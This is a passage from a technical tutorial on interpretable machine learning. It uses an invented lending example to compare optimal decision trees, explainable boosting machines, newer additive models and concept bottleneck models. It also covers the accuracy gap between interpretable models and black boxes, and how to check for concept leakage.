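If the four groups are of equal size, the default rate is 10% whether people are paid weekly or monthly, and whether their instalments are weekly or monthly. The two questions together separate people with a 5% risk from people with a 15% risk, but neither reduces the impurity on its own. A greedy algorithm will therefore choose almost any other question first, even one that reflects only chance.

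### Searching for the best tree

Optimal methods compare complete trees. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, by Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), does this by minimising

error + λ × (number of leaves),

where a leaf is an end point of the tree and λ is the price of each one.

In the basic version, "error" is the share of wrong decisions, which has the same weakness as accuracy. Since only 35% of people default even in the lender's riskiest group, the optimal tree would be a single leaf that approves everyone, with no questions. The lender should count one missed default as heavily as ten wrong refusals, in line with its costs. Suppose it also sets λ at 0.01, so every extra leaf must save 50,000 per 10,000 applicants.

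The original tree's question about debts seems wasteful because it changes no decisions at the 9.1% threshold. Suppose that 800 of the 6,400 borrowers with at most one missed payment have debts above 40% of income, and 120 of these 800 defaulted, a rate of 15%. The other 5,600 had 264 defaults, or 4.7%. The lender could ask all 6,400 about debts instead, since their answers would change some decisions.

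| Tree | Missed defaults | Wrong refusals | Cost per applicant, in wrong refusals | With 0.01 per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 7,200 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| Missed payments only | 384 | 1,184 | 0.628 | 0.648 |
| Original three-leaf tree | 384 | 1,184 | 0.628 | 0.658 |
| Debts question moved | 264 | 1,864 | 0.563 | 0.593 |

Moving one question saves 325,000 per 10,000 applicants without making the tree any longer. A greedy algorithm limited to three leaves would have picked the original tree, because the question about debts reduces impurity slightly more among people with several missed payments (by 0.0022 of the total, against 0.0019). The impurity measure is at fault here, since a greedy algorithm that used the lender's costs would have found the better tree. In the payday example, the greedy method itself is at fault.

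With 20 yes-or-no inputs and at most four questions on any path, there are more than 8 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees. Optimal methods skip nearly all of them by proving that large families of trees cannot contain the best one.

Some of the proofs need only the penalty for each leaf, which is 0.01. The best tree so far has a total of 0.593, so no tree with 60 or more leaves can beat it, even if it makes no mistakes. To be worth adding, a leaf must prevent mistakes equivalent to 80 wrong refusals in the 8,000 records. If a leaf approves 300 people of whom seven defaulted, its mistakes count as only 70 wrong refusals, so splitting it further can't lower the total.

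Others use the mistakes that a tree must make once it contains a particular leaf. Suppose a leaf contains everyone with more than two years in their job, 6,000 people with 500 defaults. Approving them gives a lower loss than refusing them, but the 500 defaults still count as much as 5,000 wrong refusals, or 0.625 per applicant. That exceeds 0.593, so the algorithm can discard every tree that contains this leaf, however those trees classify the other 2,000 people.

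The data also limit how low a tree's total penalty can go. If 500 applicants have identical answers to all 20 questions and 30 of them defaulted, no tree can separate them, so any tree must either miss 30 defaults, for a penalty of 300, or wrongly refuse 470 people. Adding up such unavoidable penalties raises the lower limit and lets the search discard more candidate trees. The algorithm also stores its results for reuse, because asking about debts and then savings leads to the same group of people as asking in the opposite order.

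Even so, the search slows down sharply as inputs and levels increase. Numerical inputs make it worse, since each possible cut-off is another question. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, by Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), therefore presents a method that searches thoroughly only near the top of the tree and fills in the lower levels greedily. With 20 questions, there are only 7,220 ways to fill the first two levels. A faster variant chooses one question at a time but judges it by the whole greedy tree that would follow. Either would find the payday pattern, since the question about paydays looks useful once the question about instalments follows it. Babbar and colleagues report running times orders of magnitude shorter than a full search, with little loss in performance. Both methods could still miss an interaction that needs several questions deep in the tree.

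### When a tree stops being readable

A tree is easiest to read when a few combinations of facts explain most of the risk, but it is clumsy when many facts each have a small, separate effect. If five yes-or-no facts each raise the log-odds a little, a tree needs up to 32 leaves to show every combination, whereas a score needs five rows. The larger tree also has fewer records in each leaf, so its percentages are less reliable.

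Trees can also change abruptly when the lender retrains them. The two positions for the question about debts were almost equally good by impurity, so a few months of new loans could move it from one branch to the other. Officers would then have to learn a new tree, even though the borrowers had barely changed. A short tree also gives everyone at a leaf the same risk estimate. Our applicant's estimated risk is 6% in the original tree, where her branch has no question about debts, and 15% in the improved one, which groups her with heavy borrowers who missed no payments at all.

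### One curve for each input

An additive model can take account of her exact debts without needing hundreds of leaves. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_j(x_j).

Here y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the risk. The function g converts the risk into log-odds, b is the baseline, and f_j is a curve showing the contribution of input j at each of its values. A risk score is a special case in which every curve has a few whole-number steps.

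For our applicant, the lender's (invented) model gives:

| Item | Contribution | Running total | Risk at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Debts at 45% of income | +0.9 | −1.3 | 21% |
| One missed payment | +0.7 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Six years in the job | −0.4 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Savings | −0.2 | −1.2 | 23% |

Her risk of 23% is far above the threshold. The second column is the whole explanation, and an officer can check it by adding five numbers. The changes in the last column depend on the order of the rows. In this order, the missed payment raises her risk by 14 percentage points, from 21% to 35%. If it came straight after the baseline, it would raise her risk by only eight points, from 10% to 18%. The lender therefore shouldn't tell her that the missed payment "added 14 points" to her risk.

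Officers also need to know what each contribution is relative to. Developers usually shift each curve so that its average over the training records is zero. For missed payments, the curve might be:

| Missed payments | Share of applicants | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | −0.5 |
| One | 15% | +0.7 |
| Two | 12% | +1.0 |
| Three or more | 8% | +1.3 |

So the +0.7 compares her with the average applicant. Compared with an otherwise identical applicant who missed no payments, her log-odds of default are 1.2 higher, so her odds are about 3.3 times as high.

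### How explainable boosting machines learn the curves

Statisticians have fitted additive models since the 1980s, often with smooth curves. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe a free software package from Microsoft that includes a newer version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It learns the curves in small steps:

1. Every curve starts at zero, so every applicant has a predicted risk of 10%.
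2. The algorithm takes one input, such as missed payments, and compares predictions with outcomes. If 18% of people with one missed payment defaulted, the prediction for them is eight percentage points too low. A standard correction divides this gap by p(1 − p), which is 0.09 here, to give 0.89 in log-odds.
3. It adds only a small part of the correction to the curve. At 1%, the contribution of one missed payment rises from 0 to about 0.009.
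4. It moves on to the next input, using the updated predictions, and keeps going round all the inputs.

For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend running 5,000 rounds at this 1% rate and averaging many models trained on different samples of the data. Each correction in an EBM comes from a very small tree that uses only one input, whereas the trees in an ordinary boosted model mix inputs freely. Adding thousands of single-input trees for missed payments still gives one value for each number of missed payments, so the finished curve is a lookup table.

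The steps are small so that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. If the algorithm corrected the whole error with the first input, any effect that input shared with later ones would be attributed to it alone.

Single curves can't capture the payday pattern, since the best curve for either input alone is flat. After fitting them, an EBM can therefore add terms for selected pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

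For paydays and instalments, the pair term would be a table with four cells, about −0.6 where the schedules match and +0.6 where they don't. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs, and showing them all would make the model hard to interpret. The usual method, FAST, ranks pairs by how much each would reduce the errors that remain after fitting the single-input curves. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the combinations used by a large pretrained model for tabular data, then adds those to an EBM. Its choices ranked better than FAST's on average over 79 small datasets, especially when the EBM could include only a few interactions. But some of these combinations involve three inputs, which no single chart can show clearly.

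### When inputs overlap

The curves have a weakness that accurate predictions can hide. Suppose the lender includes both total debts and monthly loan repayments, each as a share of income. Most people with large debts also make large repayments, so the model can divide the credit between the two in many ways:

| | Large debts | Large repayments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
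| Model 2 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.9 |
| Model 3 | +1.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 |

For anyone with both large debts and large repayments, the three models predict the same risk, but in Model 3, large repayments appear to make an applicant safer. If debts and repayments always rose and fell together, no amount of data could show which model was right, because adding any amount to one curve and subtracting it from the other would leave every prediction unchanged. In practice, a few people have large debts and small repayments, perhaps because they borrowed over 30 years. The choice between the models depends on those few records, and it matters most to those people because the models predict different risks for them.

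Nori and colleagues train the model on one input at a time, in rotation, partly to soften this problem. This tends to produce a sensible-looking model like Model 2, but the even split comes from the training method and isn't evidence that both inputs matter equally. Splitting can also hide an important reason. If the lender described debts with four overlapping inputs, each might contribute only about +0.2. The missed payment, at +0.7, would then top the applicant's list, even though her debts contributed about +0.8 in total.

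The best remedy is to drop or combine overlapping inputs before training. If the lender needs to keep several, it can add up their contributions and report them as one reason. It should also retrain the model on different samples of its records and check whether the curves keep their shapes. A monotonic constraint would rule out Model 3, but it wouldn't help the lender choose between the other two.

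### Newer additive models

Pair terms create a similar difficulty. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that a contribution from a pair belongs to both inputs, so an applicant no longer has one number for each fact. No single chart shows the full effect of an input, either. In the paper's bicycle rental example, a reader has to combine one curve with seven two-way charts to see how the hour of the day affects demand.

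The paper proposes giving an input several curves and choosing between them according to the circumstances. The hour gets one curve for working days, with peaks when people commute, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday. The lender could use one curve for missed payments when debts are above 40% of income and another when they are below. Each prediction is still the sum of one contribution per input.

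To find the divisions, the method trains a black box and looks for conditions under which an input's effect in that black box is nearly the same for everyone. It keeps only the divisions that help most, then fits the curves to the original data. By default, no input has more than four curves. In the paper's tests on 24 datasets, the models needed about eight more curves than an ordinary additive model and matched or beat EBMs with pair terms on more than half the datasets.

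The method also introduces hidden jumps. If our applicant's debts fell from 41% to 39% of her income, the model would switch to a different curve for her missed payment. Her predicted risk could then jump even though the curve for debts looks smooth there. The paper marks these jumps on its charts, and a lender using such a model would need to explain the marks to its officers.

Koike (2026) objects in *BAM* that the pair charts of an EBM can have contours too irregular for an expert to compare with what she knows. His bivariate additive models keep the pairs, but every term is a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. A few numbers give its height or depth, the position of its centre, its direction, and how far it spreads on each side. During training, each term starts as a blend of all the inputs and gradually settles on two.

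One of Koike's models predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* with only three terms. For one passenger who died, the baseline of −0.010 and contributions of 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 add up to about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. A reader can see at once that the second term determined the prediction. But the main accuracy tests used 15 terms, which leaves a reader with many charts to study, and an input may appear in several of them. Training is also sensitive to its random starting point, so Koike runs it ten times and keeps the best result.

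A third proposal stays closer to a risk score. When predicting categories, *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) allows each numerical input at most one low and one high cut-off, and gives each cut-off an ordinary weight. In records of liver disease, for example, the method flagged patients whose bilirubin, a substance in the blood, was at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of those patients, 58% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35% overall. A missing value triggers no flag, which is convenient for a lender with incomplete records, but an applicant with a very low income can then avoid the points for it by leaving it out. The method allows a separate flag for missing values, which the lender would probably need.

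All these methods come from papers published this year, and their inventors have done most of the testing. A lender that needs a dependable system today has better reason to start with an ordinary EBM with a few pairwise interactions than with one of these newer methods.

### Choosing between them

The choice depends on who reads the model, how many inputs it needs and how much those inputs interact. The numbers in this table are rules of thumb.

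| Readers and their task | Inputs | Interactions | Start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who calculate a risk by hand or from memory | Up to about 10 yes-or-no facts | Few | Risk score |
| People who need a rule they can state in words | Up to about 5 that matter | Strong, among a few inputs | Optimal tree with 10 leaves or fewer |
| People at a screen who need reasons for one case | About 5 to 30, including numbers with curved effects | None, or a few pairs | EBM |
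| Analysts with time to study charts | About 5 to 30 | Several, and conditional on other facts | EBM with more pairs, or a locally additive model |

If the lender doesn't know how strong the interactions are, it can train one EBM without pairs and another with ten, then compare their net benefit on held-out records. If the difference is small, it can leave the pairs out. If one pair accounts for most of the gain, the lender may be able to turn that pair into an ordinary input. The input "instalments match payday" would replace the four-cell table and work equally well in a score or a tree.

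The lender should also look at people for whom the candidate models predict different risks. Our applicant's predicted risk is 6% in the original tree, 15% in the improved tree, 18% in the score and 23% in the additive model, so she would get a loan only under the original tree. Nobody can observe her true risk, but the lender can find similar people in its training records, predict each person's risk with models trained on the other records, and see which model's predictions come closest to the group's actual default rate.

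The lender has six inputs for its model, its officers have a screen and three minutes, and its letters must match the calculation. An EBM with no more than two pairwise interactions suits these conditions. The lender should also train a risk score, because officers may find it so much easier to use that a small loss in net benefit is worth accepting.

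## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

The lender has chosen an additive model that its officers can read. Before committing to it, the lender should find out whether a black box would make better decisions, and by how much. Researchers have argued for decades about whether black boxes perform better, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of data.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

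Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretability does not necessarily reduce accuracy. She writes that on tables whose columns mean something to people, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression (a weighted sum on the log-odds scale) or a short list of rules.

She also argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched it everywhere could replace it. If the two agree in 90% of cases, a user can't tell whether their case is among the other 10%. An explanation can also match the predictions while giving the wrong reasons. ProPublica approximated the COMPAS reoffending score with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could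 produce much the same pattern without using race.

Two of her other objections concern how people use a score. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, though a readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

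To replace COMPAS, Rudin offers three rules that an algorithm learned from data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the comparison is better evidence about secrecy than about complex machine learning.

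Her credit example is closer to the lender's problem. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compare seven models on these data, including the following five:

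| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 69.7% | 0.757 |

These figures are averages over ten test sets, and the AUCs have margins of 0.017 to 0.028, so the order of the first four could be due to chance. A tree with seven leaves also reached about 72% accuracy. The data are unusual, though, because they cover high-risk borrowers and contain roughly as many defaulters as good customers. Rudin's own group also developed the additive model.

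Comparisons on fixed data may understate the value of a readable model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did, though she doesn't say by how much.

Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

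### Reasons for keeping the black box

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that Breiman was judging linear models and decision trees built with the greedy algorithms of 1984, and that modern algorithms find much better small models. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language.

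Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models also take more effort to build and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. But she considers that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. This argument is easier for a court system to accept than for a small lender with one analyst.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. A vendor that charges for each prediction would struggle to charge for a model made of three rules. Some people also argue that secrecy stops applicants from gaming a score. Rudin answers that in a well-designed system, people can raise their score only by becoming better borrowers. Real credit scores fall short of this, since people can raise theirs by asking for higher credit limits.

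Others say that a black box needs only a counterfactual explanation, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified". Rudin objects that several changes might each be enough, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant. A lender with a readable tree has the same problem when it writes its letters. Her objection is stronger for officers, because a counterfactual doesn't show them how to adjust a prediction for facts outside the record.

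Much of this dispute would disappear if people knew how much accuracy was at stake. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, define that price as a curve. For each limit ℓ on a model's complexity, the developer finds

the lowest c(m), subject to complexity(m) ≤ ℓ,

where c(m) is the error or cost of model m. Plotting the lowest cost against ℓ shows what each extra bit of simplicity costs. The lender has already drawn part of such a curve by cutting its inputs from 20 to two and recording the loss at each step.

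### The Rashomon set

To explain why simple models often do so well, Rudin builds on Breiman's observation that a dataset often supports many models that work differently but have almost the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crime differently.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a formal definition. Write F for a class of models, L̂(f) for the average loss of model f on the training data, and f̂ for the model in F with the lowest loss. For a chosen margin θ, the Rashomon set is

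R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

Suppose F contains all of the lender's trees with up to three leaves, and the best has a loss of 0.563 wrong refusals per applicant. The tree that uses only missed payments has a loss of 0.628. This is 0.065 higher, so the tree belongs to the Rashomon set if θ is 0.07 but not if θ is 0.05.

Now take a complex class of models and a simpler class within it. The argument that a large Rashomon set contains simple models goes as follows:

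1. Assume that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, with predictions that differ by no more than a distance δ.
2. Assume also that the loss changes smoothly, so that moving a distance δ changes it by at most Kδ for some constant K.
3. The simple model nearest to the best complex one then has a loss at most Kδ higher. If Kδ is no greater than θ, that simple model is in the Rashomon set.
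4. If the set has room for B separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a different simple model, so the set includes at least B of them.

For example, with K = 1, δ = 0.01 and θ = 0.02, the third step guarantees a simple model whose loss is at most 0.01 above the best.

The argument depends mainly on the first assumption. If every good complex model can be closely approximated by a simple one, it follows almost immediately that a good simple model exists. Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because any boosted model is equivalent to one deeper tree, and shallower trees can approximate deep ones. But a close approximation may still need more leaves than an officer can read.

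Semenova and colleagues also consider a case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good enough, a random sample of 526 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are good enough, the sample must contain 5,156 models to give a similar chance. They acknowledge that the example is artificial. Readable models are not a random sample, because they all share the limits that make them readable, and those limits may exclude a pattern needed for accurate predictions.

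### Why noisy outcomes help simple models

Two loan applicants with identical records can have different outcomes because one of them later loses her job. Among 100 applicants with a true default risk of 10%, the observed default rate will typically differ from 10% by about three percentage points. It is therefore hard to tell from such data whether a model that predicts 10% is more accurate than one that predicts 12%.

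Rudin and colleagues describe how this noise leads developers to simpler models. The noise makes the measured loss vary more from one sample to the next and widens the gap between training and test performance. A developer who notices that gap in cross-validation (the rotating check the lender used to cut its inputs) will switch to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class perform close to the best, so the developer has more good models to choose from.

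The Rashomon set can be tiny if a complicated rule determines every outcome without noise. Rudin's example of a task without noise is recognising a chair, since chance plays no part in whether a given picture contains one. Besides noise, clear differences between categories can also produce many good models. For example, almost any method can read the handwritten digits in a standard test collection.

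This also explains why a black box can be easier to replace than to explain. Its predictions are noise-free outputs of a complicated rule, so a simple approximation usually fails to match some of them. A simple model trained on real defaults only has to predict those defaults as well as the black box does, and its predictions for individual applicants can differ.

### What the argument leaves open

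None of this proves that the lender can get a good readable model. With θ at 0.07, the one-question tree counts as nearly the best, yet it costs 325,000 more per 10,000 applicants than the best tree. The theory doesn't determine how large a loss the lender should tolerate.

The lender needs a model that performs well on new applicants, but Semenova and colleagues say that nobody can check whether the corresponding set of models for new data contains a simple one. Even if it does, finding that model can be a very hard search problem. Noise also matters less as data accumulate. With 100,000 similar applicants instead of 100, the observed default rate would be accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point, and a flexible model could pick up real patterns that a small one misses.

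An easy first test is to train models with several very different standard methods. If the models perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and Semenova and colleagues consider a search for an interpretable model worthwhile. Similar performance doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

Newer algorithms can list the whole Rashomon set for some simple classes of model. One of them, TreeFARMS, produced 1,365 small trees for the COMPAS data, and a separate tool lets users browse them. The lender's officers could search such a list for a tree whose rules make sense to them. The choice affects applicants, though, because two equally good models can give different predictions for the same person. The lender should therefore choose by criteria it can defend and record its reasons.

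### What benchmarks have found

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports one of the largest comparisons of interpretable methods. It covers 137 datasets with a numerical outcome (regression) and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome (classification). It tests nine methods on regression and seven on classification, with four methods used for both. The researchers made up to 50 attempts per round to find good settings for each method, and scored it on held-out data.

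The ranking for regression was fairly stable. EBMs, the kind of additive model the lender has chosen, came first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and two other flexible methods came next. In a direct comparison of scores, the difference between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. Plain linear models were among the weakest.

There was no such ranking for classification. EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped. The main score for classification was F1, which has known faults, but a measure of the predicted probabilities gave no clear ranking either. The researchers also tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size or how balanced the outcomes were, to predict which method would perform best. This worked reasonably well for regression but hardly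 at all for classification.

The optimal trees were much smaller than greedy ones and performed almost as well, but took about 100 times as long to train. For the lender, whose task is classification, these results are a reason to try a score, a tree and an EBM rather than rely on a published ranking. The results can't show what the lender would gain from a black box, because the benchmark didn't include any.

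Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compare the accuracy of additive models and black boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes their results as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but notes that the comparison leaves out many other interpretable methods.

Neither the FICO comparison nor the 216-dataset benchmark includes recent large pretrained models for tabular data, so claims that black boxes have no advantage on such data may be out of date. A lender should include one of these pretrained models in its own test if it can.

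### Measuring the gap

Unequal effort can easily create a gap. An earlier study had found that a rival additive method, IGANN, could outperform EBMs. In the larger benchmark EBMs often did better, and its authors attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which had not allowed EBMs any interactions. Rudin warns that researchers have an incentive to tune their own method carefully and its competitors badly. The lender can avoid this by agreeing on a procedure before it starts:

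1. Use the same training records, label and test data for both models. Let the black box use all 20 legitimate inputs, even if the readable model uses six, because dropping inputs is part of the price of interpretability.
2. Give each model the same number of trial settings and about the same computing time. Choose the settings by cross-validation on the 8,000 training records, using net benefit at the 9.1% threshold.
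3. Calibrate both models without using the test data, then apply the threshold.
4. Run each finished model once on the 2,000 test records and save both decisions for every applicant.
5. Calculate the difference in cost, then use paired resampling to see how much of it could be chance.

Suppose the additive model makes the same errors as Model B in the earlier cost comparison. On the test data it misses 50 defaulters and refuses 350 good customers, while the black box misses 48 and refuses 356. Scaled to 10,000 applicants, the additive model costs 2.125 million and the black box 2.09 million (all these figures are invented). The difference comes entirely from applicants on whom the models disagree:

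| | Only the additive model is right | Only the black box is right |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 7 | 9 |
| Good customers | 66 | 60 |

The black box catches two more defaulters, saving 10,000, but rejects six more good customers, costing 3,000. The net saving is 7,000 on 2,000 applicants, or 35,000 per 10,000 applicants.

Paired resampling draws 2,000 applicants at random from the test data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference in cost using both models' decisions for each applicant drawn. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval, which here runs from about 170,000 in favour of the additive model to about 240,000 in favour of the black box.

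Keeping the pairs together matters because both models tend to make errors on the same applicants. If the lender resampled each model's results separately, the interval would run from about 450,000 in favour of the additive model to 520,000 in favour of the black box, more than twice the width of the paired interval.

Since the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown whether one model is cheaper or the two cost the same. The lender would need nearly 70,000 test applicants to distinguish a gap of 35,000 from zero. Setting the largest acceptable gap beforehand is more practical. If the head of lending had set it at 250,000, the additive model would pass, because the whole interval is below that limit.

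The interval accounts only for chance in which applicants are in the test data. Training results also vary by chance, so the lender should retrain both models on different samples of the training records and check whether the same one performs better each time.

### When a real gap is worth accepting

If the black box is clearly more accurate, the lender should first look for the reason. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) measures how much of the variation in a black box's output can be reproduced by adding up one curve per input. A low share suggests that the black box depends on interactions between inputs, and the lender might close the gap by adding a pair term to its additive model. The measure is only a rough guide when inputs overlap. On real data, 48% of the summaries built from other explanation methods reproduced more of the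 black box's variation than this supposed maximum. A low share also doesn't prove that the interactions help predict defaults, since the black box may have learned chance patterns.

The lender should weigh any remaining gap against what it gains from a readable model. A gap of 35,000 per 10,000 applicants equals seven missed defaults. Officers who understand the model can make up the difference if they catch seven more defaulters by spotting facts the model lacks, without refusing more good customers. At the top of the interval they would need to catch 48, which is much less likely. The lender also has to state the actual reasons for each refusal, so it cannot use a cheaper black box whose explanations fail the auditor's check.

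The case for an interpretable model is weaker when it is much less accurate and errors are grave. A patient would probably prefer a scanner that finds more tumours to one whose workings her doctor can follow, provided the hospital has tested it on patients like her. Rudin and colleagues themselves allow exceptions for models that are always right, for tasks where nobody needs a reason, such as outlining an organ on a scan, and for problems where building an interpretable model is impractical.

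None of those exceptions applies to the lender, so it can keep the additive model and record the black box's result beside it on the requirement page. It should repeat the comparison when it has many more loans or when a better black box appears.

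## Interpretable models for images and text

Each of the lender's inputs so far, such as missed payments and debts, means something on its own. Suppose the lender also lets applicants send a letter explaining their missed payments (also an invented example). An officer can learn little from a single word such as "hospital", because the writer may have been a patient there or may work there. Individual pixel values are even harder to interpret. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high consists of 150,528 numbers, and no doctor could say why one of them should raise the estimated risk of a tumour. A weighted sum of those numbers would have the form of an additive model, but nobody could interpret it.

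Barbiero and colleagues pointed out the difficulty of checking every possible case, which is also far greater here. A 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels allows about 10³⁰ images, but if the prediction depends only on five yes-or-no facts about the image, there are 32 combinations to check.

Simple models often match black-box models on tabular data, but images and text require a complex model to turn the raw data into features that people recognise. Most of the designs below therefore use a neural network for that first step and are meant to keep the rest of the model interpretable.

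### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts through which a prediction must pass. If x is the image or text, the model is

y = f(c(x)).

The network c gives each concept a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a simple function f predicts the outcome from those scores. For the lender's letters, f might be a sum on the log-odds scale:

| Concept | Weight | Score from the network | Contribution | After an officer's correction |
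|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Illness caused the missed payments | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.80 |
| Payments are now up to date | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Applicant has lost their job | +0.7 | 0.1 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Total | | | −1.90 | −2.54 |
| Risk of default | | | 13% | 7% |

The network has missed the illness, perhaps because the applicant wrote "I was on ward 6 until March". An officer who reads the letter can change that score from 0.2 to 1, and f recalculates the risk, which falls below the 9.1% threshold. To do this, she only needs to know what the concept means, not how c works.

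Training needs two kinds of label for each example: the outcome yᵢ and a person's judgement aᵢⱼ on whether each concept j is present. Joint training minimises

Σᵢ [ L_y(f(c(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ × Σⱼ L_c(cⱼ(xᵢ), aᵢⱼ) ],

where L_y is the error in the outcome and L_c the error in a concept. A large λ keeps the scores close to people's judgements. With a small λ, the scores can drift towards whatever helps predict the outcome, and their names become less reliable. Developers can also train the two parts separately, fitting c to the concept labels and f to the true concepts rather than the predicted ones.

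Koh and colleagues (2020) introduced this form of the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on two collections of images. On photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the jointly trained bottleneck identified the right species about 80% of the time, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, which the model graded for arthritis using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, the bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary network. Correcting the model's values for two concepts per X-ray cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

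These results made the design popular, but the tests were run under favourable conditions. A simulation, not a human expert, corrected the X-ray concepts by looking up the recorded labels, so it added no mistakes of its own. In the bird data, the researchers gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, which made the concepts unusually good at identifying species. Loan applicants' letters would be harder to handle, because no list of concepts covers everything an applicant might mention.

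Somebody also has to label the concepts. At two minutes each, officers would need 267 hours to label 8,000 letters. Developers often use a pretrained model instead, but its labels may not mean what people expect. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) made copies of a picture of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red, then used three pretrained models that handle both images and text to judge which of two copies was redder. The models mostly disagreed with one another and often got the order wrong. For two of them, swapping the pictures could change the answer. The test covered only one concept on one picture, but redness is among the easiest concepts to judge.

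### When concept scores carry extra information

Leakage occurs when a concept score predicts well because it encodes information its label doesn't cover. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a score labelled "sports" that also encodes a person's gender. The explanation looks sound because changing the score changes the output exactly as the model's arithmetic implies, but the label describes only part of what the score encodes.

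The exact value of a score can carry the extra information. Suppose the network gives an illness score of 0.91 to renters who mention an illness and 0.97 to homeowners who mention one. An officer reads both as "yes", but f can learn to treat them differently. Joint training rewards this whenever home ownership helps predict default and isn't on the concept list.

Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can also occur when the concepts are trained before the predictor rather than jointly with it. In one test, a network learned only whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second model could use those two scores to tell odd digits from even ones better than chance, even for digits that were neither 4 nor 5.

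The lender could look for leakage in three ways:

- **Round the scores.** Replace each score with 0 or 1, retrain f and compare the results. A large loss of accuracy is suspicious, though rounding also removes honest doubt, such as the difference between 0.55 and 0.95.
- **Predict something unrelated.** Train one model to predict home ownership from the concept scores and another to predict it from officers' labels for the same concepts. If the first has an AUC of 0.75 and the second 0.55, the scores contain something the labels don't.
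- **Correct the concepts.** Replace the scores with the officers' labels. If predictions get worse, f probably relied on information that the corrections removed.

The simplest remedy is to train f on people's yes-or-no labels, which have no decimals to carry extra information. This lowers accuracy, because f can no longer use anything the concepts leave out. If the lender finds that home ownership was leaking into the illness score, it can add home ownership as a concept so that everyone can see its weight.

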